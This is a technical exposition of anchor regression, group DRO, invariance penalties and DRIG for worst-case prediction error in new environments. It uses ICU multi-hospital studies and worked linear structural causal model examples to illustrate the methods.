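# Anchor regression, group distributionally robust optimisation and invariance penalties: worst-case error in new environments

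## The problem of predicting in environments absent from training

Domain generalisation is the problem of fitting a predictor to data from several sources so that it also works in a source that supplied no training data. The sources may be hospitals, cities, or camera traps that photograph wildlife. Among the many methods for this problem, anchor regression, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) and invariance penalties are three families designed to limit how badly a predictor can do in a new source.

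Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, harmonised records of more than 300,000 intensive-care stays from a Dutch hospital, a Swiss hospital and two American databases, one of which (eICU) covers 208 hospitals. They trained neural networks to predict, at each hour of a stay, whether acute kidney injury would set in within six hours. They scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect ranking). A network trained at the Swiss hospital reached 0.826 on other patients there, while one trained on the other three sources reached 0.683 at the Swiss hospital, despite drawing on about eight times as many stays.

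That gap is larger than most. The two figures for deaths at the same Swiss hospital were 0.842 and 0.791. A review of 84 studies, *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found that AUROC fell by 0.037 on average at new hospitals, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. The problem persists in newer work. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) moved models between a hospital in Dresden and an American database. They found that locally trained models generally did better once there was enough local data, and that complex models lost more performance in the move than simple ones.

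One plausible cause is that models learn local care practices. Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that if a hospital's rules prescribe certain tests whenever doctors suspect an infection, a model can predict sepsis from whether doctors ordered those tests. It will do worse in a hospital with other rules.

### Risk, and three things one might minimise

An environment is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs X and outcome Y, such as one hospital. Much of machine learning calls it a domain. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

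Rₑ(f) = Eₑ[ loss(f(X), Y) ]

where Eₑ is the average over the distribution of e. For a linear predictor with coefficients b and squared loss, the risk is Eₑ[(Y − Xb)²].

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. For a linear model with squared loss, ERM is ordinary least squares (OLS). ERM relies on the assumption that future cases come from the same population as the training cases, so that a small training error implies a small error on future cases. Pooling also weights each environment by its number of cases. eICU alone supplies about two thirds of the stays outside the Swiss hospital.

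A worst-case objective starts instead from a robustness set S, the set of distributions over which one wants protection, and picks the predictor that solves

minimise over f the maximum of Rₑ(f) over all e in S.

The worst-case risk of a predictor f over a set of environments S is its maximum risk in any of those environments, and a predictor that minimises it is a minimax solution. S is normally much larger than the set of training environments. The review *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes the task as predicting well in every environment of a large class, using data from far fewer.

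In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) compare the worst-case objective with two alternatives that both need a probability distribution over environments. The average objective minimises the expected risk in a randomly drawn environment. The quantile objective minimises the level that this risk stays below with a chosen probability, such as 90%. At 100%, it becomes the worst-case objective, except that it ignores environments of probability zero.

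Suppose there are ten equally likely hospitals. Predictor one has risk 0.10 in nine of them and 0.60 in the tenth, while predictor two has risk 0.20 in all ten. Predictor one has the lower average risk (0.15 versus 0.20) and the lower 90% quantile (0.10 versus 0.20), but the higher worst-case risk (0.60 versus 0.20), so only the worst-case objective favours predictor two. If predictor one's risk in the tenth hospital were 1.5, its average would rise to 0.24 and the average objective would also favour predictor two, but its 90% quantile would still be 0.10.

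Eastwood and colleagues object to minimising average risk across environments because a predictor that does well on average can fail in a large subset of them. They object to minimising worst-case risk because it guards against outcomes that may hardly ever occur. The second objection is reasonable, but a quantile of the risk is hard to estimate from few environments. Four hospitals, for example, provide little data for estimating the level of risk that 90% of hospitals stay below, and the theoretical bound in the paper is tight only when there are many training environments.

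### Kinds of shift

Hospitals differ in their measuring equipment, treatment policies and rules about which patients enter the data, and some hardly record certain variables. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) list these differences in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, which uses nine databases from three continents. A guarantee depends on which part of the joint distribution of X and Y each difference changes.

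Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs changes while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays the same. A hospital with older patients is an example if a patient of a given age and condition runs the same risk there as elsewhere. Differences in the inputs are easy to detect. In *Application of convex hull analysis for the evaluation of data heterogeneity*, classifiers identified which of two hospitals a patient came from with an AUROC of at least 0.94 for every pair. It is harder to check that the distribution of the outcome given the inputs is unchanged, because this requires outcomes from the new hospital.

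In the reverse case, *label shift*, the frequency of the outcome changes but the distribution of inputs among patients with a given outcome stays the same. In the data of Rockenschaub and colleagues, 15.8% of the eligible patients died in the Dutch hospital and 5.5% in eICU. If nothing else differed, a patient whose signs implied a 50% risk of death in the Dutch hospital would, by Bayes' rule, have a risk of about 24% in eICU. A model moved unchanged from the Dutch hospital to eICU would rank patients correctly but overstate every risk.

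A *subpopulation shift* changes the proportions of groups that were all present in training. Surgical patients made up 72% of admissions in the Dutch data and 19% in eICU, so a large error on surgical patients would raise a model's average error much more in the Dutch data than in eICU.

A *mean shift of the inputs* changes the average of an input without changing its spread, as would happen if one unit kept every patient's blood pressure 5 mmHg higher than other units do. A *change of noise level* alters the variance of the residuals, the differences between outcome and prediction, within an environment. A less precise measuring device can cause this when the outcome is a laboratory value. The change in noise level adds the same amount to the squared-error risk of every predictor, so no choice of coefficients removes it.

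The last kind is a *change in the relation of outcome to inputs*, usually caused by a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. That effect should hold in any hospital. But clinicians give the drugs to severely ill patients, so their use is also associated with higher mortality, and severity is a hidden confounder to the extent that the records don't capture it. The strength of this association depends on local policy. Where doctors prescribe vasopressors more freely, the patients who receive them are less ill on average, so a model from a stricter hospital overstates their risk.

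### A linear model with a hidden confounder

A structural causal model, which may be linear, writes each variable as a function of its direct causes plus noise. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, and an intervention changes one equation and leaves the rest in place. A shift intervention adds some amount to one variable, and the change passes to everything downstream of it.

A small model from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, shows the consequences. The noise terms εH, εX and εY are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, H is a hidden confounder, and v is the shift that distinguishes one environment from another:

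H = εH
X = v + H + εX
Y = X + 2H + εY

The training data come in equal parts from two environments, v = 1 and v = −1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. OLS gives 5/3 because a high X tends to come with a high H, which also raises Y. In *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020) state the general rule that OLS returns the causal coefficients plus a bias of Cov(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, H) δ, where δ is the effect of H on Y. In the pooled data, X has variance 3 and covariance 1 with H, and δ is 2, so the bias is 2/3.

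Within a single environment, the best prediction of Y from X is 2X − v. The relation between Y and X therefore changes across environments, even though the only intervention is a shift in the mean of X. Such a shift is covariate shift only when there is no confounder.

To find the risk of an arbitrary coefficient b, substitute the equations into Y − bX. The residual is (1 − b)v + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)εX + εY, and its mean square is

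R(b, v) = (1 − b)²v² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

At b = 1 the shift drops out and the risk is 5 in every environment, but at any other b the first term grows without limit as v grows. So if the robustness set contains arbitrarily large shifts of X, the causal coefficient, b = 1, is the only minimax solution.

More generally, in a linear structural causal model, the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case risk over all interventions on variables other than Y. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) extends this result to models with hidden confounders. The extension holds for linear predictors if the interventions make X vary without bound in every direction. It holds for both linear and nonlinear predictors if one intervention makes X independent of the confounder.

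For protection against shifts of limited size the answer is different. If the robustness set contains the shifts with |v| ≤ c, the maximum of R(b, v) lies at |v| = c, and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = 1 + 2 / (2 + c²).

When c = 1, the size of the shifts in training, the minimax coefficient equals the OLS coefficient, 5/3. It falls towards the causal value of 1 as c grows. The table gives the risk of three coefficients under shifts of different sizes. The middle coefficient is the minimax solution for c = 1.8.

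| Shift v | OLS, b = 1.67 | b = 1.38 | Causal, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 3.76 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.24 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 5.08 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 7.41 | 5.00 |

OLS has lower risk than the causal coefficient until the shift reaches 2, twice the shift in the training data. If shifts that large never occur, using the causal coefficient only increases the risk, by 55% when there is no shift. The intermediate coefficient does better than either at a shift of 1.8, but worse than the causal one once shifts exceed about 2.9. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a minimax solution's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal predictor's over any part of the set for which the solution was computed, but can be higher outside that set.

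The causal coefficient does not protect against every shift either. With v = 0, adding a shift t to the confounder H gives the causal coefficient a risk of 5 + 4t² and OLS a risk of about 3.22 + 1.78t², which is lower for every t. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same pattern in a second model, where the causal coefficient does worse than OLS at every size of shift in H. The minimax property concerns interventions on the inputs, so it does not cover a new hospital whose patients are sicker in ways that nobody records.

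### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Training data describe the training environments. Without a restriction on how other environments may differ from these, nobody can solve the worst-case problem, and Christiansen and colleagues construct an example that makes the reason plain. In a simplified form, with an observed variable A that shifts X and an unknown positive number σ, it runs:

H = σεH
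X = A + εX + H/σ
Y = X + εY + H/σ

Because H/σ equals εH, the distribution of A, X and Y is the same for every σ. In a new environment where an intervention sets X equal to H, Y = (1 + 1/σ)X + εY, so the best coefficient is 2 if σ = 1 and 1.1 if σ = 10. No amount of training data can distinguish these two cases. Any coefficient other than the causal one can also have an arbitrarily large risk in the new environment, because the variance of X there is σ².

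Predicting in new environments remains difficult without a causal model. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) does not assume linear mechanisms and requires only finite second moments (the averages of squares and products of the variables). However, its guarantee covers only new environments whose second moments stay within a bound, built from the average of two training environments and a multiple of the difference between them. The assumption linking old and new environments is now part of the definition of the robustness set instead of the causal model.

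Each of the three families makes its own assumption about how new environments relate to the training data. Anchor regression assumes that they differ by shifts in the directions along which an observed anchor variable, such as the hospital label, already moves the training data, up to a size set by the penalty strength gamma. Group DRO, which minimises the highest loss over given groups, protects a new environment provided it is a mixture of those groups. The invariance penalties assume that the mechanism producing the outcome is the same everywhere, so that a property that holds across the training environments will also hold in new ones. For invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the property is that one final predictor, applied to suitable features of the inputs, is best in every environment. For variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), it is that the risks are equal, and Eastwood and colleagues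 note that recovering the causal predictor from equal risks also requires assuming that its noise level does not change between environments.

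## Anchor regression and its worst-case guarantee

Anchor regression is linear regression with a penalty on differences between environments. These differences are described by an anchor variable A, an observed variable along which the data shift and which is not caused by the inputs X or the outcome. A can be an environment label, coded as a 0/1 indicator for each hospital, or a numerical measurement. The choice of anchor determines which shifts the method protects against, so an analyst who wants predictions that hold up across places or laboratory batches needs an anchor that records the place or batch. The method uses A only in training and predicts from X alone, so the fitted model can also make predictions for a hospital that has no label.

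### The objective

Suppose that all variables have mean zero over the pooled training data, and let P_A Z be the best linear prediction of a variable Z from A. Rothenhäusler and colleagues split the residual Y − Xb into the part that A predicts and the remainder. Their estimator is the coefficient vector b that minimises

E[ ((Y − Xb) − P_A(Y − Xb))² ] + γ E[ (P_A(Y − Xb))² ]

where E is the average over the training distribution and gamma (γ), a number of at least 0, sets the strength of the penalty.

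When A is an environment label, the part of a residual that A predicts is the mean residual of the environment the case comes from. Write μₑ(b) for the mean residual in environment e, σₑ²(b) for the variance of the residuals there, and wₑ for the environment's share of the data. The objective becomes

Σₑ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ Σₑ wₑ μₑ(b)²

or the average residual variance plus gamma times the average squared mean residual. The risk in an environment is μₑ(b)² + σₑ²(b), so at gamma = 1 the objective is the ordinary pooled squared error. Above 1, it is that error plus (γ − 1) times the average squared mean residual. The extra term penalises a model that predicts systematically too high in some hospitals and too low in others.

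For example, two models could be compared on data from two equally large hospitals. Model one has residual variance 4 in each hospital and mean residuals of 1 and −1. Model two has residual variance 6 in each and mean residuals of 0.5 and −0.5. OLS selects model one because its pooled error is 5, against 6.25 for model two. At gamma = 4, the anchor regression losses are 8 for model one and 7 for model two, so anchor regression selects model two.

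### Computation

The estimator needs no special software, because it is ordinary least squares on transformed data. The transformation replaces X by X + (√γ − 1)P_A X and Y by Y + (√γ − 1)P_A Y. With centred variables and an environment label as the anchor, this shifts every case by (√γ − 1) times the mean of its environment, which stretches the differences between environments and leaves those within each environment unchanged. If gamma is 4 and the average blood pressure in one hospital is 5 mmHg above the overall average, the transformed average is 10 mmHg above it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificially perturbed, and warn that the p-values and confidence intervals from the least-squares fit are not valid.

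### From partialling out to instrumental variables

Anchor regression reduces to familiar estimators at particular values of gamma. At gamma = 0, differences between environment means get no weight, and the method is *partialling out*, which subtracts from every variable the part that A predicts and regresses what remains. When A is an environment label such as the hospital, this uses only comparisons within hospitals. At gamma = 1, the method is OLS.

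As gamma goes to infinity, the coefficients approach those of *two-stage least squares*, the standard instrumental-variables estimator. An instrument is a variable that influences X, is unrelated to the hidden confounder, and affects Y only through X. Two-stage least squares predicts X from the instrument and then regresses Y on that prediction, so it uses only the variation in X that the confounder did not produce. With a valid instrument, it therefore recovers the causal coefficient. If several coefficient vectors make the penalty zero, anchor regression converges to the one with the lowest pooled error.

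The estimators between these points also have a history in econometrics. Martin Emil Jakobsen pointed out to Rothenhäusler and colleagues that, for a finite sample, anchor regression coincides with the *k-class* estimators, which Theil and Nagar proposed in the late 1950s for estimating causal coefficients. A k-class estimator minimises

‖Y − Xb‖² − κ ‖(Y − Xb) − P_A(Y − Xb)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squares over the sample. Dividing the anchor objective by gamma gives this expression with κ = 1 − 1/γ. OLS has κ = 0, two-stage least squares has κ = 1, and gamma = 5 corresponds to κ = 0.8. The econometricians wanted a better estimate of a causal coefficient from a limited sample. Anchor regression uses the same formula for prediction, where an intermediate value can be the best choice even with unlimited data.

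### The theorem and its proof

The guarantee concerns data from a linear structural causal model. Stack the inputs, the outcome and the hidden confounders into one vector Z = (X, Y, H). In training,

Z = BZ + ε + MA

where the matrix B contains the effects of the variables on one another, M contains the effects of the anchor on each of them, and ε is noise with mean zero that is independent of A. In a new environment, a shift v takes the place of MA:

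Z = BZ + ε + v

The vector v has one entry for each variable, so it can shift inputs, outcome and confounders. The robustness set C(γ) contains every v for which

vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

The symbol ⪯ means that (uᵀv)² is at most γ E[(uᵀMA)²] for every vector u. A shift v therefore belongs to the set if its squared size in every direction is at most γ times the mean squared size of the training shifts in that direction. The set is an ellipsoid whose shape comes from the training data. Its width grows with the square root of γ, so protecting against shifts twice as large requires quadrupling γ.

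Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for every b, the anchor objective equals the highest risk of b over all shifts in C(γ). The coefficients that minimise the objective are therefore the minimax solution for that set.

1. Solving the training equation gives Z = (I − B)⁻¹(ε + MA), where I is the identity matrix. The residual Y − Xb is a weighted sum of entries of Z, so it equals rᵀ(ε + MA) for some vector r that depends on b.
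2. The noise is unrelated to A, so the part of the residual that A predicts is rᵀMA and the remainder is rᵀε. The anchor objective is therefore E[(rᵀε)²] + γ E[(rᵀMA)²].
3. In the new environment the residual is rᵀ(ε + v). The noise has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes and the risk is E[(rᵀε)²] + (rᵀv)².
4. By the definition of C(γ), with u = r, the term (rᵀv)² is at most γ E[(rᵀMA)²]. The shift v = Kr / √(rᵀKr), with K = γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ, belongs to the set and reaches this bound. The maximum risk is therefore the expression in step 2.

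The matrices B and M appear in the proof but not in the objective, so an analyst does not have to know or estimate them, or even know which variable causes which. With one input, one confounder and one anchor, the model class contains 512 causal graphs, and the same formula applies to all of them. The theorem also holds for random shifts that vary from case to case, if the average of vvᵀ satisfies the same bound.

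At gamma = 1, the set may not contain every training environment, because it reflects an average over their shifts. An environment with a share wₑ of the data is guaranteed to be in the set once gamma reaches 1/wₑ, which is 20 for a hospital with 5% of the patients. A gamma this large also widens the ellipsoid in all the other directions, and CVaR anchor regression tries to reduce this widening.

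The number of anchors affects the shape of the set. Suppose a single anchor raises one input by 1 and the confounder by 2. The set is then a line segment, containing only shifts that move the confounder twice as far as the input. If a second, unrelated anchor acts on the input alone, the set becomes an ellipse and includes shifts that move the input but not the confounder. Rothenhäusler and colleagues see this as a reason to include many anchors, but note that anchors for shifts that will never recur make the predictions needlessly conservative.

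### Which assumptions the proof needs

The proof assumes linear equations with the same coefficients everywhere. If a hospital gives all its patients somewhat more of a drug than other hospitals do, that is an additive shift, and the theorem can cover it. If its doctors respond more strongly to severity, a coefficient in B changes, and so does the vector r. The risk in step 3 then no longer has the form that the training data imply. Nonlinear versions of the method keep the penalty, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues find it harder to describe which shifts they protect against.

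The anchor must also be exogenous, meaning that none of the other variables influence it. A hospital label is not exogenous if patients are transferred to one hospital because they are severely ill, since severity then helps determine the label. This selection can change the spread of severity as well as its mean. In a gene expression application, Rothenhäusler and colleagues use anchors that they describe as not strictly exogenous, since some are computed partly from the expression data.

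Unlike the instrument in instrumental variables estimation, the anchor may act directly on the outcome or on the hidden confounder. If it does, the coefficients for large gamma lose their causal meaning but keep the worst-case guarantee. The equations may also contain feedback loops, as Bühlmann and Ćevid allow in their review of the method.

The equality also holds when noise levels differ. The original theorem assumes that ε is independent of A, which rules out a hospital with noisier measurements than the rest. In *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, Londschien (2026) proves the same equality under the weaker condition that ε and A are uncorrelated. This is enough because the four steps above use only means, variances and covariances.

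Under the weaker condition, the guarantee may not bound the risk in a noisy environment even if the robustness set includes that environment's shift, as Londschien notes. This is because the term E[(rᵀε)²] is an average over the training environments. Suppose two equally large environments have shifts of the same size, but the independent noise in Y has variance 0.2 in one and 1.8 in the other. The objective includes the average variance, 1, so the risk in the noisier environment is 0.8 higher than the objective implies, whatever b is.

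### The coefficient path in a worked example

The small model from the previous section, with its hidden confounder H, is Example 2 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues. The environment label, 1 or −1, now serves as the anchor A, so that X = A + H + εX and, as before, Y = X + 2H + εY. The residual Y − bX has mean (1 − b)A in environment A, and the anchor objective is

(3 − b)² + (1 + γ)(1 − b)² + 1

and setting its derivative to zero gives b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

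The three special cases are easy to confirm by hand. Within an environment, X has variance 2 and covariance 4 with Y, so partialling out gives 4/2 = 2, which matches the formula at gamma = 0. OLS gives 5/3. Between the environments, the means of X and Y both differ by 2, so two-stage least squares gives 2/2 = 1, the causal coefficient.

The anchor moves only X and has mean square 1, so C(γ) consists of the shifts of X by at most √γ. This is why b, with γ = c², equals the minimax coefficient 1 + 2/(2 + c²) that the previous section derived for shifts up to c. Substituting b into the objective gives the guaranteed worst-case risk, 1 + 4(1 + γ)/(2 + γ).

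| Gamma | Coefficient | Largest shift covered | Worst risk up to that shift | Risk at shift 1.8 | Risk at shift 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (partialling out) | 2.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| 1 (OLS) | 1.67 | 1 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| 3.24 | 1.38 | 1.8 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 6.10 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 2.24 | 4.43 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| infinity (causal) | 1.00 | any | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

At a shift of 1.8, the best gamma is 1.8² = 3.24, but every gamma between 1 and about 18.7 gives a lower risk than partialling out, OLS or the causal coefficient.

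At a shift of 4, the causal coefficient has the lowest risk in the table. The risk of anchor regression with gamma = 5 is only 7% higher, although its guarantee only covers shifts up to 2.24. The risk of OLS is more than twice that of the causal coefficient. In this model, anchor regression has a lower risk than the causal coefficient for all shifts below √(2 + 2γ), which is 3.46 when gamma is 5. This threshold depends on the model's coefficients, and the theorem does not guarantee one in general.

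### When the anchor shifts the confounder

In the table, a larger gamma brings the coefficient closer to the causal one. This happens because the anchor is a valid instrument. The picture changes when the anchor acts on the confounder, as in this illustrative model:

H = A + εH
X = H + εX
Y = X + 2H + εY

with A and the noise terms as before. H could be a severity of illness that nobody records, X a vital sign that reflects it, and A a label for two hospitals, one of which treats sicker patients.

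The residual is now (3 − b)H + (1 − b)εX + εY, with mean (3 − b)A. Minimising the anchor objective gives b = (4 + 3γ)/(2 + γ), which rises from 2 at gamma = 0 to 3 as gamma goes to infinity. The causal coefficient is still 1. If a new environment shifts H by t, the risk of b is

(3 − b)²(1 + t²) + (1 − b)² + 1

| Shift t of the confounder | Partialling out, b = 2 | OLS, b = 2.33 | Gamma = 5, b = 2.71 | Causal, b = 1 |
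|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 12.00 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 41.00 |

The causal coefficient predicts poorly because it doesn't use the information X carries about H. A patient with a high X is probably severely ill, and severity also raises Y through a second route. A coefficient above 1 uses X as a proxy for H as well. At b = 3 the confounder drops out of the residual, and the risk is 5 however far H shifts. The second model of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, from the previous section, behaves similarly. In that model, partialling out and OLS are slightly better than anchor regression for small shifts of the confounder, and the risk of anchor regression with gamma = 5 grows only slowly as the shift gets larger.

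Two-stage least squares gives 3 here because the anchor raises the mean of X by 1 and the mean of Y by 3. This estimate of the effect of X on Y is wrong by a factor of three, but it is the minimax solution for predicting Y in hospitals whose patients differ in severity, for shifts of any size.

The protection still depends on what the anchor moved in training. In Example 2, the anchor moved only X, and a larger gamma makes predictions worse when a new environment shifts H. The coefficient for gamma = 5 then has a risk of 4.02 + 2.94t², compared with 3.22 + 1.78t² for OLS.

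### What happens as gamma grows without limit

Both examples have a coefficient that makes the mean residual zero in every environment. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the general requirement the *projectability condition*. It holds if there are no more anchors than inputs and the covariance matrix between anchors and inputs has full rank. For k environments and data with mean zero, k − 1 indicators suffice as anchors, so the condition holds if at least k − 1 inputs respond to the environments in sufficiently different ways. Analysts can test the condition on their training data.

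If it holds, some b satisfies rᵀMA = 0, and its residual has the same distribution under shifts of any size in the directions along which the anchor moved the training data. Its risk is constant over those shifts, so the worst-case risk of anchor regression stays bounded as gamma grows. The limiting coefficients are also replicable, meaning that new data with arbitrary shifts in the same directions, and with noise that differs only by a common scale factor, will give the same limit.

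A case where the condition fails is a model in which the anchor acts only on Y:

H = εH
X = H + εX
Y = X + 2H + A + εY

The mean residual in environment A is A for every b, because X has the same mean in every environment and carries no information about the shift. Anchor regression therefore returns b = 2 at every gamma. The guarantee still holds, but anchor regression gives no improvement over OLS, and the worst-case risk rises linearly with gamma.

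The condition also matters for a test of confounding that Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose. They prove that if partialling out and the limit for large gamma give the same coefficients, so does every gamma in between. They call this property *anchor stability*. Under further conditions, stable coefficients are the causal effects of the inputs on the outcome, and no hidden variable confounds them. These conditions include projectability, a causal graph without loops, an anchor that acts on each input, and no effects that cancel out by coincidence.

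In Example 2, we can detect the confounder because the endpoints, 2 and 1, differ. Without the term 2H, both would be 1. The model in which the anchor acts only on Y shows why the conditions are necessary. Its estimated coefficient is 2 at every gamma, although the causal coefficient is 1.

### Gamma as a quantile of the risk

For Gaussian data, gamma has a second interpretation that needs no causal model. Suppose that X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The conditional risk at a given value of A is the expected squared error among cases with that value. It equals the residual variance, which for Gaussian data is the same at every value of A, plus the squared mean residual. The mean residual is Gaussian with mean zero and some variance s², so its square is s² times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom.

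The α-quantile of the conditional risk is therefore the residual variance plus q s², where q is the α-quantile of that chi-squared distribution. This is the anchor objective with gamma = q. The 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution is 3.84, so anchor regression with gamma = 3.84 minimises the 95% quantile of the conditional risk. The corresponding gamma is 2.71 for the 90% quantile and 6.63 for the 99% quantile. OLS, with gamma = 1, minimises the 68% quantile.

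If A in Example 2 is Gaussian with variance 1, the formula for the coefficient stays the same because the objective depends only on variances and covariances. At gamma = 3.84 the coefficient is 1.34, and the 95% quantile of its conditional risk is 4.32. The same quantile is 4.93 for OLS and 5.00 for the causal coefficient.

This is the quantile objective that Eastwood and colleagues proposed for domain generalisation, in a case simple enough to solve exactly. The connection is closer in a version for separate data sets. If each data set has its own shift, drawn from one Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and the data sets are otherwise alike, the anchor objective is a quantile of the risk in a new data set from the same source.

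The quantile interpretation of gamma depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. With the original anchor of 1 or −1, the conditional risk in Example 2 is the same in both environments, so every quantile equals the pooled error, which OLS minimises. For real data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against taking gamma from the chi-squared distribution and recommend cross-validation over whole environments. The theorem needs no Gaussian assumption, so gamma is still the squared reach of the robustness set.

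### Estimation from limited data

The guarantee applies to the coefficients that unlimited training data would give. With real data, environments of very different sizes are a problem because the penalty weights each one by its share of the cases. One large database can dominate, and small hospitals may contribute almost nothing to the shape of the robustness set. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend weighting all environments equally when their sizes differ this much. The theorem still applies, but the training shifts are then averaged over environments instead of patients.

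Small environments then limit the precision. For data with many inputs, Rothenhäusler and colleagues add a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero, and they bound the loss from estimation. Under Gaussian noise and some conditions on the inputs, the worst-case risk of the estimate exceeds the minimum by an amount of order

s (log d + log k) / n_min

where s is the number of nonzero coefficients in the minimax solution, d the number of inputs, k the number of environments and n_min the size of the smallest environment. An ordinary lasso on pooled data has an error of order s log d / n, with n the total number of cases. Adding a hospital with 100 patients to three hospitals with 10,000 each can therefore make the bound much weaker, even though the data have grown.

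Few cases per environment also reduce the effect of gamma. Londschien points out that the squared average of n residuals overestimates the squared mean residual by σ²/n on average. The penalty therefore falls partly on noise. For environments of equal size n, the effective gamma, meaning the weight on the squared mean residual relative to the weight on the variance, works out as

γn / (n + γ − 1)

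which cannot exceed n. In hospitals with thousands of patients the difference is negligible. With hourly data and one environment per day, n is 24, and a nominal gamma of 10 acts like 7.3. Its guarantee reaches shifts 2.7 times the typical size in training, instead of 3.2 times.

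## Anchor regression for variance shifts, classification and decision trees

The anchor penalty uses only the mean residual of each environment, so it has no effect when environments differ in spread but not in average. It also assumes a numerical outcome and a linear model. DRIG extends the method to variance shifts and keeps the full worst-case guarantee for linear models. Distributional anchor regression handles yes-or-no outcomes and anchor boosting uses decision trees, but neither keeps the full guarantee.

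### Variance shifts and DRIG

Suppose the doctors in one hospital raise some patients' blood pressure and lower that of others, without changing the average. Every linear model then has the same mean residual there as in a hospital that leaves blood pressure alone, so anchor regression returns the OLS coefficients at every gamma. Londschien proved that anchor regression tolerates such differences in spread, but the method doesn't use the information they provide about how the outcome responds when blood pressure changes.

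Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, exploit them by comparing risks instead of mean residuals. Their method, DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), takes one environment, numbered 0, as a reference and minimises

R₀(b) + γ Σₑ wₑ (Rₑ(b) − R₀(b))

DRIG is OLS on the reference environment alone at gamma = 0 and OLS on the pooled data at gamma = 1. If the mean residual in the reference environment is zero, the difference Rₑ − R₀ equals μₑ² + (σₑ² − σ₀²), so gamma multiplies both the squared mean residual and the change in residual variance. If the environments differ only by mean shifts and the reference is unshifted, DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective.

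The guarantee assumes a linear structural causal model with the same coefficients everywhere, while the noise εₑ, which includes the influence of hidden confounders, may have a different distribution in each environment. Write Sₑ for E[εₑεₑᵀ], the matrix of average squares and products of the noise terms. The reference must have the smallest noise in every direction, so that S₀ ⪯ Sₑ for all e. DRIG then minimises the worst-case risk over all new environments whose noise v satisfies

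E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S₀ + γ Σₑ wₑ (Sₑ − S₀)

Here v is the whole noise term of the new environment, whereas in the anchor regression theorem it was a shift added to the noise. In the proof, the residual in environment e is rᵀεₑ for some vector r that depends on b, so the risk there is rᵀSₑr. Substituting this into the objective gives rᵀ(S₀ + γ Σₑ wₑ(Sₑ − S₀))r, which is the highest risk that any v in the set can produce.

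In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) compare the two bounds for shifts of the inputs. If the shift in environment e has mean mₑ and covariance matrix Vₑ, anchor regression covers shifts with second moments up to γ Σₑ wₑ mₑmₑᵀ, and DRIG covers those up to γ Σₑ wₑ (mₑmₑᵀ + Vₑ). With one unshifted and one shifted environment, the anchor regression bound allows shifts in only one direction, regardless of the number of inputs, while the DRIG bound can allow shifts in every direction if the variances of all the inputs change.

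The small model with a hidden confounder shows the difference. Keep X = v + H + εX and Y = X + 2H + εY, and let two equally large hospitals supply the training data. In the reference hospital v is 0, and in the other it varies from patient to patient with mean 0 and variance 4. The risk of b depends only on the mean square q of the shift:

(1 − b)²(1 + q) + (3 − b)² + 1

OLS and anchor regression both use the pooled value q = 2 and give b = 1.5. DRIG uses q = 2γ and gives b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ), which is 1.17 at γ = 5.

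| Mean square of the new shift | OLS and anchor regression, b = 1.5 | DRIG with gamma = 5, b = 1.17 | Causal, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 4.39 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 |
| 25 | 9.75 | 5.08 | 5.00 |

The DRIG guarantee covers shifts with a mean square of up to 10. If every patient's X at a hospital is 3 units higher, the shift has a mean square of 9, so the guarantee covers that hospital too, even though the training data contained no mean shift. However, when nothing shifts, DRIG's risk is 25% higher than that of OLS.

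As gamma grows, b approaches the causal coefficient, even though the hospital label is useless as an instrument here. Shen and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the environments shift the inputs in enough directions and do not directly shift the outcome or the confounders. One extra environment can be enough if it changes the variance of every input, whereas two-stage least squares with environment labels needs more environments than inputs.

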